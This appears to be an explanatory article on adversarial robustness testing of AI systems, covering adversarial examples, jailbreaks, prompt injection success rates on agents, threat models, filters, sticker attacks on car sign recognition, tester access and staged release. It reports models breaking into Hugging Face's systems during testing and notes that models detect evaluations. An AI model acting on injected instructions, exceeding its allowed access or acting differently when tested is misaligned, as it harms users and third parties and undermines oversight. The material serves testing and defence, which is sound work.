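# Adversarial Robustness Testing of AI Models Before Wide Deployment

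## Adversarial inputs and why ordinary testing misses them

Adversarial robustness testing checks how an artificial intelligence system behaves when someone chooses its inputs to make it fail. Such an input is an *adversarial input*, and the system's *adversarial robustness* is how well it keeps behaving as intended when given such inputs. Adversarial inputs are a concern in any non-cooperative environment, where some of the people supplying inputs want the system to fail. Examples include email, where spammers write to get past the filter as much as to reach the reader, and public chatbots.

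In ordinary testing, a developer collects inputs that resemble what users will probably send, runs the system on them and counts the errors. This estimates how often the system fails when nobody is trying to make it fail. The failure rate can be very different when someone is looking for the system's weak points.

Adversarial inputs vary by system. For an image classifier, which assigns each picture to a category, the usual form is the *adversarial example*. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) defines this as a natural-looking input produced by a small, well-crafted change to a real one, intended to cause a wrong output. The paper illustrates this with a picture of a panda and an altered copy that looks the same to a person. The classifier labels the original correctly and the copy incorrectly.

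Language models, which write text in reply to text, come with *safeguards*, measures meant to stop a system from giving harmful help or taking harmful actions. Examples include training a model to refuse certain requests and using a filter to check its answers. A *jailbreak* is an input that a user gives a model to make it do what its safeguards should prevent, and that succeeds. Suppose a school's homework helper should give hints but never full solutions. A pupil who gets full solutions by presenting the exercise as a scene in a play has jailbroken it.

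In a *prompt injection*, a third party hides instructions in material that a model reads while working for a user. For example, the owner of a recipe site might add a line, in text the same colour as the background, telling any AI assistant to praise a particular brand of saucepan. A visitor who asks an assistant to summarise the recipe then gets an advertisement along with it. The visitor is the victim here, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a terminology published by the US standards agency NIST, uses the term more broadly to include some attacks that users type in themselves, so it calls the saucepan case "indirect" prompt injection.

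### Where the field came from, and when the tests happen

Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, trace the study of adversarial inputs to work on spam filtering in 2004, although many papers date it to 2014, when attacks on image classifiers became widely known. Vassilev and colleagues mention a forerunner from 1988. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, described how spammers beat early filters by inserting innocent words and breaking up suspicious ones with punctuation, then found new tricks once the filters caught up. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, measured how few added words such an attack needs. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, turned to image classifiers and coined the term "adversarial examples". They made barely visible changes to correctly classified photographs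 that caused AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, to label them all as ostriches. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered an explanation and a much faster way to produce such images. Research has since moved largely to language models.

Dalvi and colleagues, who studied spam filtering, observed that a classifier's performance can fall quickly after release as adversaries learn to defeat it. Biggio and Roli concluded that designers should simulate likely attacks, fix the weaknesses they find, and repeat this before releasing the system, because designers who only react will always be exposed to attacks nobody has seen yet.

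Before wide deployment, a present-day language model works, but only the developer's staff, invited testers and perhaps a limited group of trial users can reach it. Afterwards the public uses a *deployed system*, which is the model together with the filters, instructions, tools and account rules around it. Much of the difference is scale. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a model may answer safely throughout a small trial and still reveal dangerous information once it handles billions of requests. Leading developers use the period before release for *red teaming*, in which people or programs make organised attempts to cause a system to fail and so find its weaknesses. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes the purpose of such evaluations as using testers' queries to infer how the model will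 respond to queries from the public.

### Average performance, natural variation and the worst case

What we can infer from a test depends on what it measured. Most tests measure average performance, the share of typical inputs that a system handles correctly. A more demanding test measures stability under natural variation, such as when someone repeats a question, rewords it or takes a photograph in worse light without meaning to cause trouble. An adversarial test measures worst-case performance, which is how well the system does when someone searches for the most damaging input within stated limits. "Robustness" alone can refer to either of the last two, so it helps to say "natural robustness" or "adversarial robustness".

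Even without an adversary, a model's average performance can differ noticeably from its robustness to small changes in the input. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three variants that rename objects, reorder clauses or change the layout but keep the same logic and difficulty. Each of 18 models answered every question six times. The researchers used those answers to estimate how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it tried each of the four questions in a family four times.

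The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. On the 16-answer measure, they averaged 86% and ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%.

Some drop in accuracy from single tries to whole families is expected. If a model were right 97% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get 16 answers in a row right only about 61% of the time. The best models did better than that because errors cluster, and a model tends to get the same question wrong repeatedly and the rest right. In one family about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while the other three questions produced hardly any errors. The averages also hide differences between models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 trailed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on single tries and by 29.4 points on whole families.

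Safeguards show a similar sensitivity. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* reports an experiment in which a language model rewrote each harmful query 25 times. Small rewordings that preserved the meaning changed the estimated probability of a harmful answer enough to make the estimate for any one query a poor guide to the model's behaviour.

Even so, 86% is not a worst-case figure, because nobody was attacking the models. Kelly and colleagues kept a question or variant only if at least one model on a panel of earlier systems failed it at least once, so the benchmark is harder than a random sample of everyday requests. But 16 of the 18 models came out after the questions were finished, and all 18 got the same questions. Someone attacking a particular model would write many more variants, see which ones it failed, and write new ones based on those. The worst result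 over every possible rewording cannot be better than the result over four of them, and it may be far worse.

### A linear classifier in numbers

A linear classifier multiplies each input number by a fixed weight, adds the products to get a score, and compares the score with a threshold. For example, a classifier might take 10,000 inputs, the brightness of each pixel in a 100-by-100 picture on a scale from 0 to 1, and give each a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01. Each pixel may become brighter or darker by 0.02. Changing one pixel by this amount moves the score by 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002.

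If all the pixels change at random, each up or down with equal chance, roughly half the changes raise the score and half lower it, so they nearly cancel. The typical size of a sum of independent random steps grows with the square root of their number, so the score typically changes by 0.0002 × √10,000 = 0.02.

An attacker who knows the signs of the weights can raise the score by brightening the pixels with positive weights and darkening those with negative ones, or lower it by doing the reverse. Every change then pushes the score in the same direction, so it moves by 0.0002 × 10,000 = 2. That is a hundred times as much as the random change moved it, even though no pixel changes by more than before.

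Goodfellow and colleagues showed that a change matched to the signs of the weights moves the score by ε*mn*, where *n* is the number of inputs, *m* is the average size of the weights and ε is the most each input may change. The effect grows in proportion to the number of pixels, even though the limit on each pixel stays fixed. The effect of random noise grows only with √*n*, so the attacker's advantage over noise also grows with √*n*, and large inputs such as photographs are the most exposed.

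A tester is very unlikely to find the damaging change by trying random ones. Suppose the picture scores 1 above the threshold, and the matched change takes it to 1 below, so the classifier gets it wrong. For a random change to reach the threshold, at least 7,500 of the 10,000 pixels would have to move in the harmful direction. A random draw moves about 5,000 of them that way, give or take 50, and the chance of reaching 7,500 is less than one in 10^542. A tester who tried a million random changes could expect the largest to shift the score by about 0.1, and would correctly report that the classifier had passed every time.

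Random testing can miss rare failures. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) considers a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure, so the system is very hard to tell apart from one that never fails. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) warns that standard evaluation of agents trained by trial and error detects rare catastrophic failures so inefficiently that it can create a false sense of safety.

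Researchers have since made progress on the part of this problem that involves no attacker. Jones and colleagues estimate the probability that each test query produces the unwanted behaviour, and track how the highest of these probabilities rises as the number of queries grows. The rise is regular enough to forecast failures at up to a thousand times the number of queries tested. But the forecast is still extrapolated from a sample of queries, and the attacker in the linear example did not choose inputs by sampling.

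### What happens on real data

Real classifiers behave much as the calculation suggests. Szegedy and colleagues compared chosen and random changes on small networks that read handwritten digits. Two of the networks made no errors under random noise with a typical size of 0.1 per pixel, but misclassified every image under chosen changes of about 0.06. Even when random noise made the digits hardly readable, 51% of a sample was still classified correctly. Goodfellow and colleagues tested the exact linear case, a simple classifier that tells 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when each pixel could shift by a quarter of the brightness range, which is visible but leaves the digits legible.

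Earlier work on spam filters showed the same thing. Lowd and Meek attacked two common types, both of which are also linear classifiers that give each word a weight. An attacker who could send test messages and see which got through needed to add about 30 well-chosen words to get half of the blocked spam past either filter. Adding random dictionary words made a message look more like spam.

Training on random noise does not help much either. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit-reading network this way, and it still misclassified between 86% and 90% of the adversarial examples, about as many as a network without such training.

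It is less clear how far the linear account explains deep networks, which stack many layers of non-linear steps. Attacks based on the account work on deep networks, and for years that was the main argument in its favour. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption that networks behave linearly near an input and found it false for the networks it examined. They were markedly non-linear even close to an input, and more so in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. The example therefore proves that many tiny changes can add up to a large one, and that random trials will miss it, but it does not establish why a particular deep network fails.

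### Robust accuracy

Ordinary accuracy is the share of test inputs that a system gets right. *Robust accuracy* is the share it still gets right under every allowed change. Calculating this for the linear classifier requires no search, because no allowed change can move the score by more than 2. A picture therefore counts only if its score is on the correct side of the threshold by more than 2. If 95 of 100 pictures are on the correct side but only 40 are there by more than 2, accuracy is 95% and robust accuracy is 40%.

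The general definition, in the form that Carlini and colleagues give, takes the worst loss for each test input and then averages over the inputs:

E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max L(f(x′), y) ], over all x′ with D(x, x′) < ε

Here x is an input with correct answer y, x′ is an altered version of x, f is the model, D measures how far x′ is from x, and L is the loss. If L is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, robust accuracy is one minus this quantity.

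An average is easy to estimate from a few hundred or a few thousand samples, but the "max" is usually infeasible to compute for a deep network, so testers use the worst input their attack found instead. If the attack succeeds, the failure certainly exists, but if it doesn't, either there is no failure or the attack was too weak. The measured robust accuracy may therefore be too high, sometimes badly so.

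Robust accuracy also depends on which changes the attacker is allowed to make. For images, researchers settled on small changes to each pixel. This limit is convenient but does not match every real attack. A malware author, for example, can rewrite a program as heavily as he likes, provided it still does its damage. Even within the pixel limit, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) judge the problem largely unsolved after a decade of work, in *Position*. Language models have no comparable limit. A harmful answer is a failure whatever the user typed, so researchers almost always let the attacker write anything, as Rando and colleagues note. The limits then have to come from a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows, can change and can spend.

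## Who attacks, and what access the tester has

Testers could use different threat models for the homework helper, which should give hints but never full solutions. In one, the attacker is a pupil who wants answers to tonight's homework, sees only what appears on the screen, can type anything, and will give up after half an hour. In another, the attacker is a company that wants to copy thousands of worked solutions and can pay programmers to send queries around the clock. The helper might withstand the pupil but not the company, so a tester has to state which attacker the test represents.

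Carlini and colleagues argue that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is often either impossible to disprove or trivially false, since an attacker with no limits could alter the model. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, warns against comparing attack success rates across threat models. A sticker that makes a machine fail at its task poses a different risk from a hidden trigger that makes it do something the attacker chose, and a higher success rate for one doesn't make it more dangerous than the other.

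### Goal, knowledge and budget

An attacker who wants a picture of a cat labelled as anything except a cat has an *untargeted* goal. Wanting it labelled specifically as a dog is a *targeted* goal, which is harder to reach. Sometimes only one kind of error helps the attacker. For example, a malware author wants a malicious program to pass as harmless, but gains nothing if a harmless program is flagged as malicious.

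An attacker with *white-box access* sees the model's internals, including its weights, the numbers set by training, while one with *black-box access* sees only outputs. Vassilev and colleagues use "gray-box" for cases in between, such as when an attacker knows how a network is laid out but not its weights. Black-box access also varies. Some services return a probability for every possible answer, others return only the answer, and some limit the number of queries.

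An attacker with the weights can calculate which change to the input does the most damage, as in the linear example, while an attacker without them has to estimate it by trial and error. Vassilev and colleagues consider black-box attacks the most practical, and explain that researchers study white-box attacks mainly to see how a system performs in the worst case.

Carlini and colleagues recommend testing for that worst case. They follow Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from nineteenth-century cryptography that defenders should assume the attacker knows how the defence works. The defender may still keep a small secret, like an encryption key, but it should be easy to replace and impossible to work out by sending queries. A system that withstands every white-box attack also withstands every black-box one, but the reverse isn't true. If a test finds a system more robust against the better-informed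 attacker, the test was flawed, because that attacker could always ignore the extra information.

Researchers usually measure the attacker's budget in queries, which leaves out the attacker's own time. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues for threat models based on cost. It examines a 2021 contest in which teams had to get fake login pages past a black-box detector with as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, but the third-placed team submitted a solution first and the winners last. Both teams relied on their knowledge of the field. The winners were more efficient by query count, but an attacker short of time might well prefer the third-placed team's approach.

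Academic work seldom reports such costs. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on adversarial machine learning among 1,549 papers from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Three of the 88 gave a cost in money, and none counted human effort.

### What the attacker may change

For images, researchers can write the limit in one line. A digital picture stores brightness in whole steps from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1. A common rule is then

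|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ 8/255, for every i

where xᵢ is one brightness value in the original picture and x′ᵢ is the same value in the altered one. The attacker may change every value at once, but none by more than eight steps, or about 3% of the range.

This limit keeps the correct answer fixed. Without it, an attacker could replace the cat with a dog, but "dog" would then be the right label and the attack would not have revealed a mistake by the model. A change of eight brightness steps almost never turns a cat into a dog, so the original label still applies, and a program can score thousands of attacks without anyone looking at the pictures.

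A jailbreak has no correct answer of this kind to protect. Capping the number of words an attacker may change would only rule out things that real users can do, such as inventing a role for the model or leading up to the request over a long conversation. A user who wants instructions for making a poison doesn't start from somebody else's message and edit it. Without any limit, though, some "successes" are empty, as Rando and colleagues point out. A user who asks a model to repeat a harmful text gets harmful output, but learns nothing that wasn't in the request.

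### Do real attackers follow the pixel rule?

Critics have long doubted that the pixel rule describes anyone who attacks real systems. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues sorted attackers by what they can submit and looked for a realistic example of each kind.

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input, changed so little that nobody could notice | None found |
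| A given input, changed in any way that keeps its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright detector |
| Anything that looks innocent | A disguise that beats a face-recognition camera while guards look on |
| Anything that carries a certain payload | Spam that still advertises, malware that still runs |
| Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

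Papers of the time often justified their work with the example of a stop sign altered almost invisibly so that a self-driving car misreads it. Gilmer and colleagues replied that an attacker could put a bag over the sign or knock it down. Neither attack requires knowledge of machine learning, and both work from every angle and in any light. Signs also blow over in the wind, so the car has to cope with missing ones.

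They also tested the handwritten-digit classifier that was then the best under the pixel rule. It failed every time they altered only the background and left the digit easy to read. Drawing a line across the picture at a random angle also made it fail, after a median of six tries.

Apruzzese and colleagues looked for evidence of what attackers do in practice. They searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved adversarial examples or gradients (calculations used to find which change to an input does the most damage). They then obtained about 9,000 web pages from July 2022 on which a security company's phishing detector had been unsure. Most were unlike anything in the detector's training data. In a small sample of the rest, they found tricks that had been around for decades.

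This evidence is suggestive but has gaps. An incident database contains only what somebody noticed and reported. A very precise attack would have left the phishing detector confidently wrong, so the page would never have entered the sample. Apruzzese and colleagues concede they can't prove their answer. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same case for systems that detect intruders on a computer network. Outsiders don't have the weights of such a detector, and its owners don't build it to answer outsiders' queries.

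Defenders of the pixel rule reply that it is a minimum requirement. Carlini and colleagues grant that passing the test doesn't make a system robust to realistic attacks, but consider it almost certain that a system that fails the test will also be vulnerable to those attacks. Rando and colleagues call passing the test "necessary" but "not sufficient". Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote both the 2018 criticism and the 2019 reply, had intended the pixel rule as a toy problem that would be easy to score.

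The reply is convincing when the attacker can set every pixel, as someone uploading a file to an online service can. It is weaker when the attacker has to print a sticker and rely on a camera to capture it, because print and daylight blur changes of eight steps. In that case, failing the pixel test is a bad sign, but it doesn't show whether any sticker would work.

For chatbots, research is closer to practice because researchers and real attackers can type the same things. Rando and colleagues judge that people are still better than automated methods at finding the worst inputs. Automated methods are catching up, though. In February 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) introduced one that produces jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

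### Non-cooperative environments

Asking who supplies the inputs helps a tester judge how non-cooperative an environment is. A camera that inspects bottles in a factory gets all its inputs from the factory's owner, who wants it to work. An email filter gets its inputs from strangers. An assistant that reads web pages has a cooperative user, but anyone may have written the pages.

An attacker's freedom also depends on the bystanders. In the examples from Gilmer and colleagues, people who watch the pirated boxing match are on the attacker's side and will put up with a badly cropped picture, while the guard beside the face-recognition camera is trying to catch the attacker. The attacker therefore has much more freedom with the boxing match.

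How much robustness is worth depends partly on how common attacks are. Suppose that attackers supply a share *p* of the inputs. The system's overall accuracy is then

(1 − *p*) × ordinary accuracy + *p* × accuracy under attack

Suppose an ordinary classifier gets 95% of normal inputs right and none of the attacked ones, while a hardened version gets 90% and 50%. The hardened version is more accurate overall only if *p*, the share of inputs that are attacked, is above about 9%. Gilmer and colleagues show a real comparison between a hardened image classifier and an undefended one, in which the break-even point was 7.1%.

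The formula treats all errors as equally bad, but they seldom are. One leaked set of weapon instructions may do more harm than a million clumsy answers. The share of attackers also changes with the system, since a weakness they can profit from will attract more of them.

### A deployed system, layer by layer

Testing the model alone, by sending attacks straight to it and reading its replies, can overstate or understate how vulnerable the deployed system is. Filters and account rules stop some attacks that would have worked on the model alone, while tools and the software that connects the system's parts create openings that the model doesn't have on its own.

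A typical chatbot has an input filter that checks each message before the model sees it and an output filter that checks the answer before the user sees it. In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how much difference these filters make. They used 417 harmful requests and ten published jailbreak methods to attack a range of models, and recorded how often each attack drew a harmful answer from the model and how often it would have got past six filters. An attack counts as a success only if it gets past the input filter, draws a harmful answer from the model, and gets that answer past the output filter.

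One of the methods uses a second language model to rewrite a request repeatedly, building on the most promising versions. Without a filter, it succeeded for 98% of the requests on Mistral-7B, a small open model. But only 28% of its attempts got past both stages of OpenAI's moderation filter, and only 8% got past Llama Guard, a filter from Meta. The attack can't succeed against the whole system more often than it gets past the filter, so a tester who reported 98% would have overstated the danger at least threefold.

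The filters also flagged harmless requests. Prompt Guard, another filter from Meta, let almost no attacks through, but it flagged all 417 harmless requests that the researchers had written for comparison. Llama Guard flagged 6% of them, and OpenAI's o3, a general model used as a filter, flagged 14%. A test of a whole system therefore needs to include harmless requests, because otherwise a filter that blocks everything will get the best score.

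Most of these attacks came from researchers who were trying to fool models and had no filter in mind, so the experiment doesn't show that filters have solved the problem. An attacker who knows about the filter can try to get around it with an adaptive attack, which is designed for the specific system. The models in the experiment are also old.

The model usually comes with a system prompt, standing instructions that the provider adds before the user's first message. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, the test report released with the model in July 2026, Anthropic reports that the safety instructions on its chat site made the model handle harmful requests better than it did without a system prompt. Other companies that build on the model may write different instructions or none, so a result from the chat site doesn't carry over to their products.

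Tools have a larger effect because they let a model read web pages, click buttons and run programs. Third parties can hide instructions in what the model reads, and the model can act on them. VentureBeat reported results from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, a prompt injection failed in all 200 attempts. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt worked 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. Within 200 attempts, attackers succeeded in 78.6% of cases without the safeguards and in 57.1% with them. The model was the same throughout, so someone who saw only the coding result would not have known the risk on a desktop.

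Later models did better in tests of browsing. According to VentureBeat, single attempts to hijack Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026 worked 31.5% of the time without safeguards and 0.5% of the time with them. For Claude Opus 5, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives a success rate of zero across 129 test scenarios. A developer who licensed Opus 4.8 and left out the safeguards would face a success rate much closer to 31.5%.

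The connections between layers can fail even if every layer works. In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) reviewed machine-learning products with millions of users and had full access to their workings. Many of the flaws they found were in the ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models. In one pattern, a model failed to stop an invalid input, and the models after it then processed data they were not meant to handle. Someone who tested each model separately would have missed this.

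Rate limits and account bans make repeated attempts harder, though they don't make any single attack less likely to work. Evtimov and colleagues found that attackers seldom succeeded on the first try, even when they knew every component, and recommended that systems stop responding after several suspicious inputs. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, the outer layers of Facebook's spam defences likewise exist to block attacks that depend on large numbers of queries.

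Suppose an attack takes 320 queries, as the winning attack in the phishing contest did, and the provider flags 5% of queries and closes an account at the third flag. An account then lasts 60 queries on average, so the attacker needs five or six accounts. That would deter a casual attacker but is unlikely to deter a criminal group that buys accounts in bulk.

Filters, usage limits and account bans don't protect a model whose weights anyone can download. An attacker can run the model without them and retrain it to remove its refusals. The bare-model test is therefore the right one for such a model.

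### Attacks on commercial cars

Many new cars use a camera to read road signs and display them to the driver. Researchers had designed stickers that hide a sign from such software, but had tested them mainly on academic models. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, measured how differently such attacks work on academic models and on the systems sold in cars.

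The team borrowed or rented four car models from popular brands, all from 2023 or 2024. Two could read stop signs and three could read speed-limit signs, for five car-and-sign pairs. The researchers had no access to the cars' software, so they recreated three published attacks and computed the stickers for each on two openly available sign detectors. They tested all 30 combinations of attack, detector, and car-and-sign pair three times each. They ran the tests on the roof of a parking garage on sunny afternoons, with the cars moving at 5 miles per hour. Every car read the unaltered signs correctly every time.

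The attack failed in all three runs for 28 of the 30 combinations and succeeded in all three for the other two. The overall success rate was 6.67%, whereas the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% on models other than the ones used to design the attacks. The earlier results also didn't predict which attack would work. The method with the best reported rate, 89.8%, failed on every car, while the one with the worst, 18.9%, produced one of the two successes.

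The 6.67% is an average over all the cars, and no single car in the study missed one sign in fifteen. Both successes involved the stop sign and the same car, which missed the sign every time with either of those two stickers and read it correctly with the other four. The average therefore doesn't describe the risk to that car's owner.

Wang and colleagues suspected that part of the explanation was the cars' memory. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still acted as if the sign were there. An attack that hides a sign from such a car has to work throughout the approach, because the car will store the sign after a single correct reading. Suppose the approach has ten stretches and a sticker works 90% of the time in each, independently. A test of the model would measure a 90% success rate, but the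 sticker would hide the sign for the whole approach only 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of the time. Memory helps an attack that makes the car detect a sign that isn't there. If the attack works only 10% of the time in each stretch, it will still succeed at least once in 65% of approaches.

When the researchers recalculated published results in this way, the success rates of some attacks fell from between about 50% and 90% to 6.6% or less. But memory can't explain the results of their own road tests, because the one car without memory resisted every attack and the car that was fooled by two of them had it. The cars' recognition models probably differ in other ways that nobody outside the companies can see.

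The researchers also ran each combination only three times, which is too few to distinguish an attack that always works from one that works most of the time. They estimate that their findings cover a third of US cars with sign recognition sold in 2023, but that estimate includes every car from five brands, and they tested only one model from each of four of those brands.

### What an outside tester gets to see

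Wang's team had the same access as an attacker who buys a car. Testers of language models sometimes get more. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists what they may need, including versions of a model with reduced safeguards, permission to retrain it, and information about how the developer monitors use. Versions with reduced safeguards help because, if a filter blocks every attack, the tester can't find out what the model would do for an attacker who got past it.

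The developer decides how much access outsiders get, and it is often only black-box. *Frontier AI Auditing* names some exceptions. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK's AISI have had deeper access to models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release, and the non-profits METR and Apollo Research have run pilots with developers. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes levels of access. The most demanding level allows more than 20 working days for testing and could include white-box access, which no outside evaluator had yet tried on a closed model (one whose weights the developer keeps private).

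Actual conditions can be far from this. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some testers had only days with a new model, down from weeks. Several teams often had to share one capped connection. If that connection allowed ten queries a minute, the teams together could make 72,000 queries in five days of non-stop testing. A chatbot with a hundred million users gets more than that in the first minutes after release, and people who want to break it can keep trying for months.

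Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, told Axios that testing windows are short and access is limited because companies let testers in voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side." A tester who publishes an embarrassing result may not get access to the next model. Axios relied on a handful of people in the field and didn't count how many teams work under such conditions. But testers depend on the developer even when it is generous, because they can't insist on access that it chose to give.

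Testers also have trouble knowing which system they tested. Rando and colleagues note that developers often update closed models without announcing it, so researchers can't tell whether a weakness has gone because somebody fixed it or because they are now testing a different model. At a minimum, a tester should record the date and the exact version of the model and its filters, and ask the developer to keep both unchanged until the test is over. The filters matter because a system can change while its model's name stays the same. Evtimov and colleagues recommended updating the defences around a model and leaving the model itself alone, because that is faster.

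A tester who sends hundreds of attacks from an ordinary account looks like an attacker and may be banned before the test is finished. The ban is worth recording, since real attackers would face it too, but the tester still won't know how the model would have handled the remaining attacks. It makes sense to test the model and its filters through an account that the provider has exempted from bans, and to use ordinary accounts to measure how quickly bans take effect.

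### Permission, disclosure and isolation

A tester who attacks a system without the owner's agreement may break the provider's terms, and in some cases the law on unauthorised access to computers. A written agreement should therefore specify which systems the tester may attack, by what means, and what happens to any dangerous material the model produces. The owner can only give permission for its own systems, so if an assistant under test can send email or log in to other companies' websites, the agreement doesn't cover those companies' systems.

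Testers also have to decide whom to tell. Software security researchers customarily report a flaw privately, give the maker time to fix it, and publish afterwards. Wang and colleagues did much the same with the car makers and agreed not to say which car models they had tested. Manufacturers may be more willing to cooperate on those terms, but owners of the vulnerable car have no way of knowing that their stop-sign display can fail.

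The custom fits AI systems less well, because a fix may be slow or may not exist. Evtimov and colleagues found that known weaknesses in deployed models often persisted for a long time because other software depended on the old model's outputs. They called for a shared public record of failures, like the one that has long existed for software flaws. A record of jailbreaks would need care, because attackers can use a working example as soon as it appears. In September 2025, AISI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published an examination of how far software security's disclosure practices can carry over to AI safeguards. Apruzzese and colleagues favour bug bounties, which are payments for reported flaws.

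Tests can also harm outsiders. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during safety testing, Axios reported. That test measured what the models could do and did not use adversarial inputs. A robustness test of an agent carries the same danger, which may be greater because the tester is deliberately trying to provoke harmful actions. For example, a test that plants an instruction to forward a customer's files should use a made-up customer, because the assistant might comply.

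The test environment therefore needs to be isolated, with imitation websites and mailboxes, passwords that don't unlock any real account, and no internet access. The drawback is that an imitation may not behave like the real thing, and models increasingly detect evaluations. Chan also doubted that any isolated environment would reliably contain a system much more capable than the people who built it.

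### Staged release

Even skilled testers can only imitate real attackers. A developer can learn from real attackers at lower risk by releasing a system in stages, perhaps to a thousand users, then to fifty thousand, and then to everyone. At each stage, staff check the usage logs for attacks and fix what they can before letting in more people. If something goes badly wrong, they can close access while few people are exposed.

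Gilmer and colleagues explain why this order of events helps. A defender who has already seen the attacks can collect examples and train the system on them, and so is in a much better position than one who has to prepare for every possible attack in advance. The advantage lasts only until attackers adjust to the new version, so a developer needs to keep watching after each repair.

A stage also has to be large enough to include attackers. Suppose one user in 10,000 is a capable, determined attacker. The chance of having at least one is about 10% among a thousand users and over 99% among fifty thousand. If a first stage of a thousand users passes without incident, the developer therefore learns almost nothing about such attackers. The chance is lower still if the developer chooses the early users, because people who apply for a trial or come recommended are probably less hostile than the public.

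Some attackers will also wait for wide deployment. A spammer who finds a way past a filter during a small trial has good reason to keep it secret until the filter protects millions of mailboxes. A developer who publishes a model's weights can't return to a more limited release, because people who have downloaded the weights can keep using them.

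## Why a test must adapt to the system it attacks

Attackers who get blocked try something else. A *static test* can't do that, because it gives every system the same fixed set of inputs. For example, a tester might have 200 messages that present an exercise as a scene in a play and have drawn full solutions from AI homework helpers. A developer can cut the success rate of those messages to zero by filtering out requests for plays, but a pupil who asks for a film script may still get the answers.

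A static test can still reveal a problem. If 60 of the 200 messages work despite the filter, the helper has a weakness regardless of the list's quality, so only a low success rate is hard to interpret.

### What a failed attack proves

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) that an attacker needs only one method that works, while a defender has to show that no method does.

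Each attack therefore puts only an upper limit on robust accuracy. If an attack fools a classifier on 40 of 100 pictures, the robust accuracy is at most 60%, but it could be as low as zero. If a second attack fools the classifier on 40 of the other 60, only 20 pictures survive both attacks and the limit falls to 20%. A tester who calculated accuracy separately for each attack would report 60% twice. Carlini and colleagues recommend counting a picture as safe only if it survives every attack.

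Published attacks run unchanged are a poor test of a new defence. Researchers tuned them on older defences, so they may fail for reasons unrelated to the new one's robustness. Testers have to design an adaptive attack after the defence is complete, and adapt it again if the developer changes the defence.

### How a defence can hide a weakness

White-box attacks on image classifiers usually work in small steps. For every brightness value in the picture, a program calculates how fast the classifier's loss (its measure of error) would rise if that value increased slightly. These rates make up the *gradient*. The program moves each value a little in the direction that raises the loss, cuts back any change that exceeds the limit, and repeats:

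x ← clip(x + α · sign(∇L))

Here x is the picture, ∇L is the gradient, α is the step size, and "clip" brings every value back within the allowed range.

The search fails if the gradient gives no useful direction. A defence can make the gradient useless without removing any adversarial examples, an effect called *gradient masking*.

The linear classifier described earlier shows how a small change to a system can make a test miss its weaknesses. An attacker could move the classifier's score by 2 by shifting each of the 10,000 pixels by 0.02. If the classifier rounds its score to the nearest 0.0001 before comparing it with the threshold, hardly any picture changes category. But a tiny change to a pixel no longer affects the rounded score, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. A search that follows the gradient never leaves its starting point, and a tester who relied on it would find no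 adversarial examples, even though the attacker's original change still moves the score by 2.

An attacker who has the program can delete the rounding step, attack the rest, and use the result against the full classifier. An attacker who sees only the rounded score can brighten one pixel at a time by 0.02 and note whether the score rises or falls by 0.0002. About 10,000 queries reveal the sign of every weight.

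Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, give a similar example and then describe a published defence that did much the same by accident. The defence took the exponential of a number and then the logarithm of the result, which changes nothing mathematically but made the gradients unstable on a computer. When the researchers removed the two operations, the defence stopped working.

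### Re-tests of published defences

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences against white-box attacks accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. None came with a mathematical proof of robustness. Seven relied on gradient masking, and the researchers broke six of those completely and the seventh partially.

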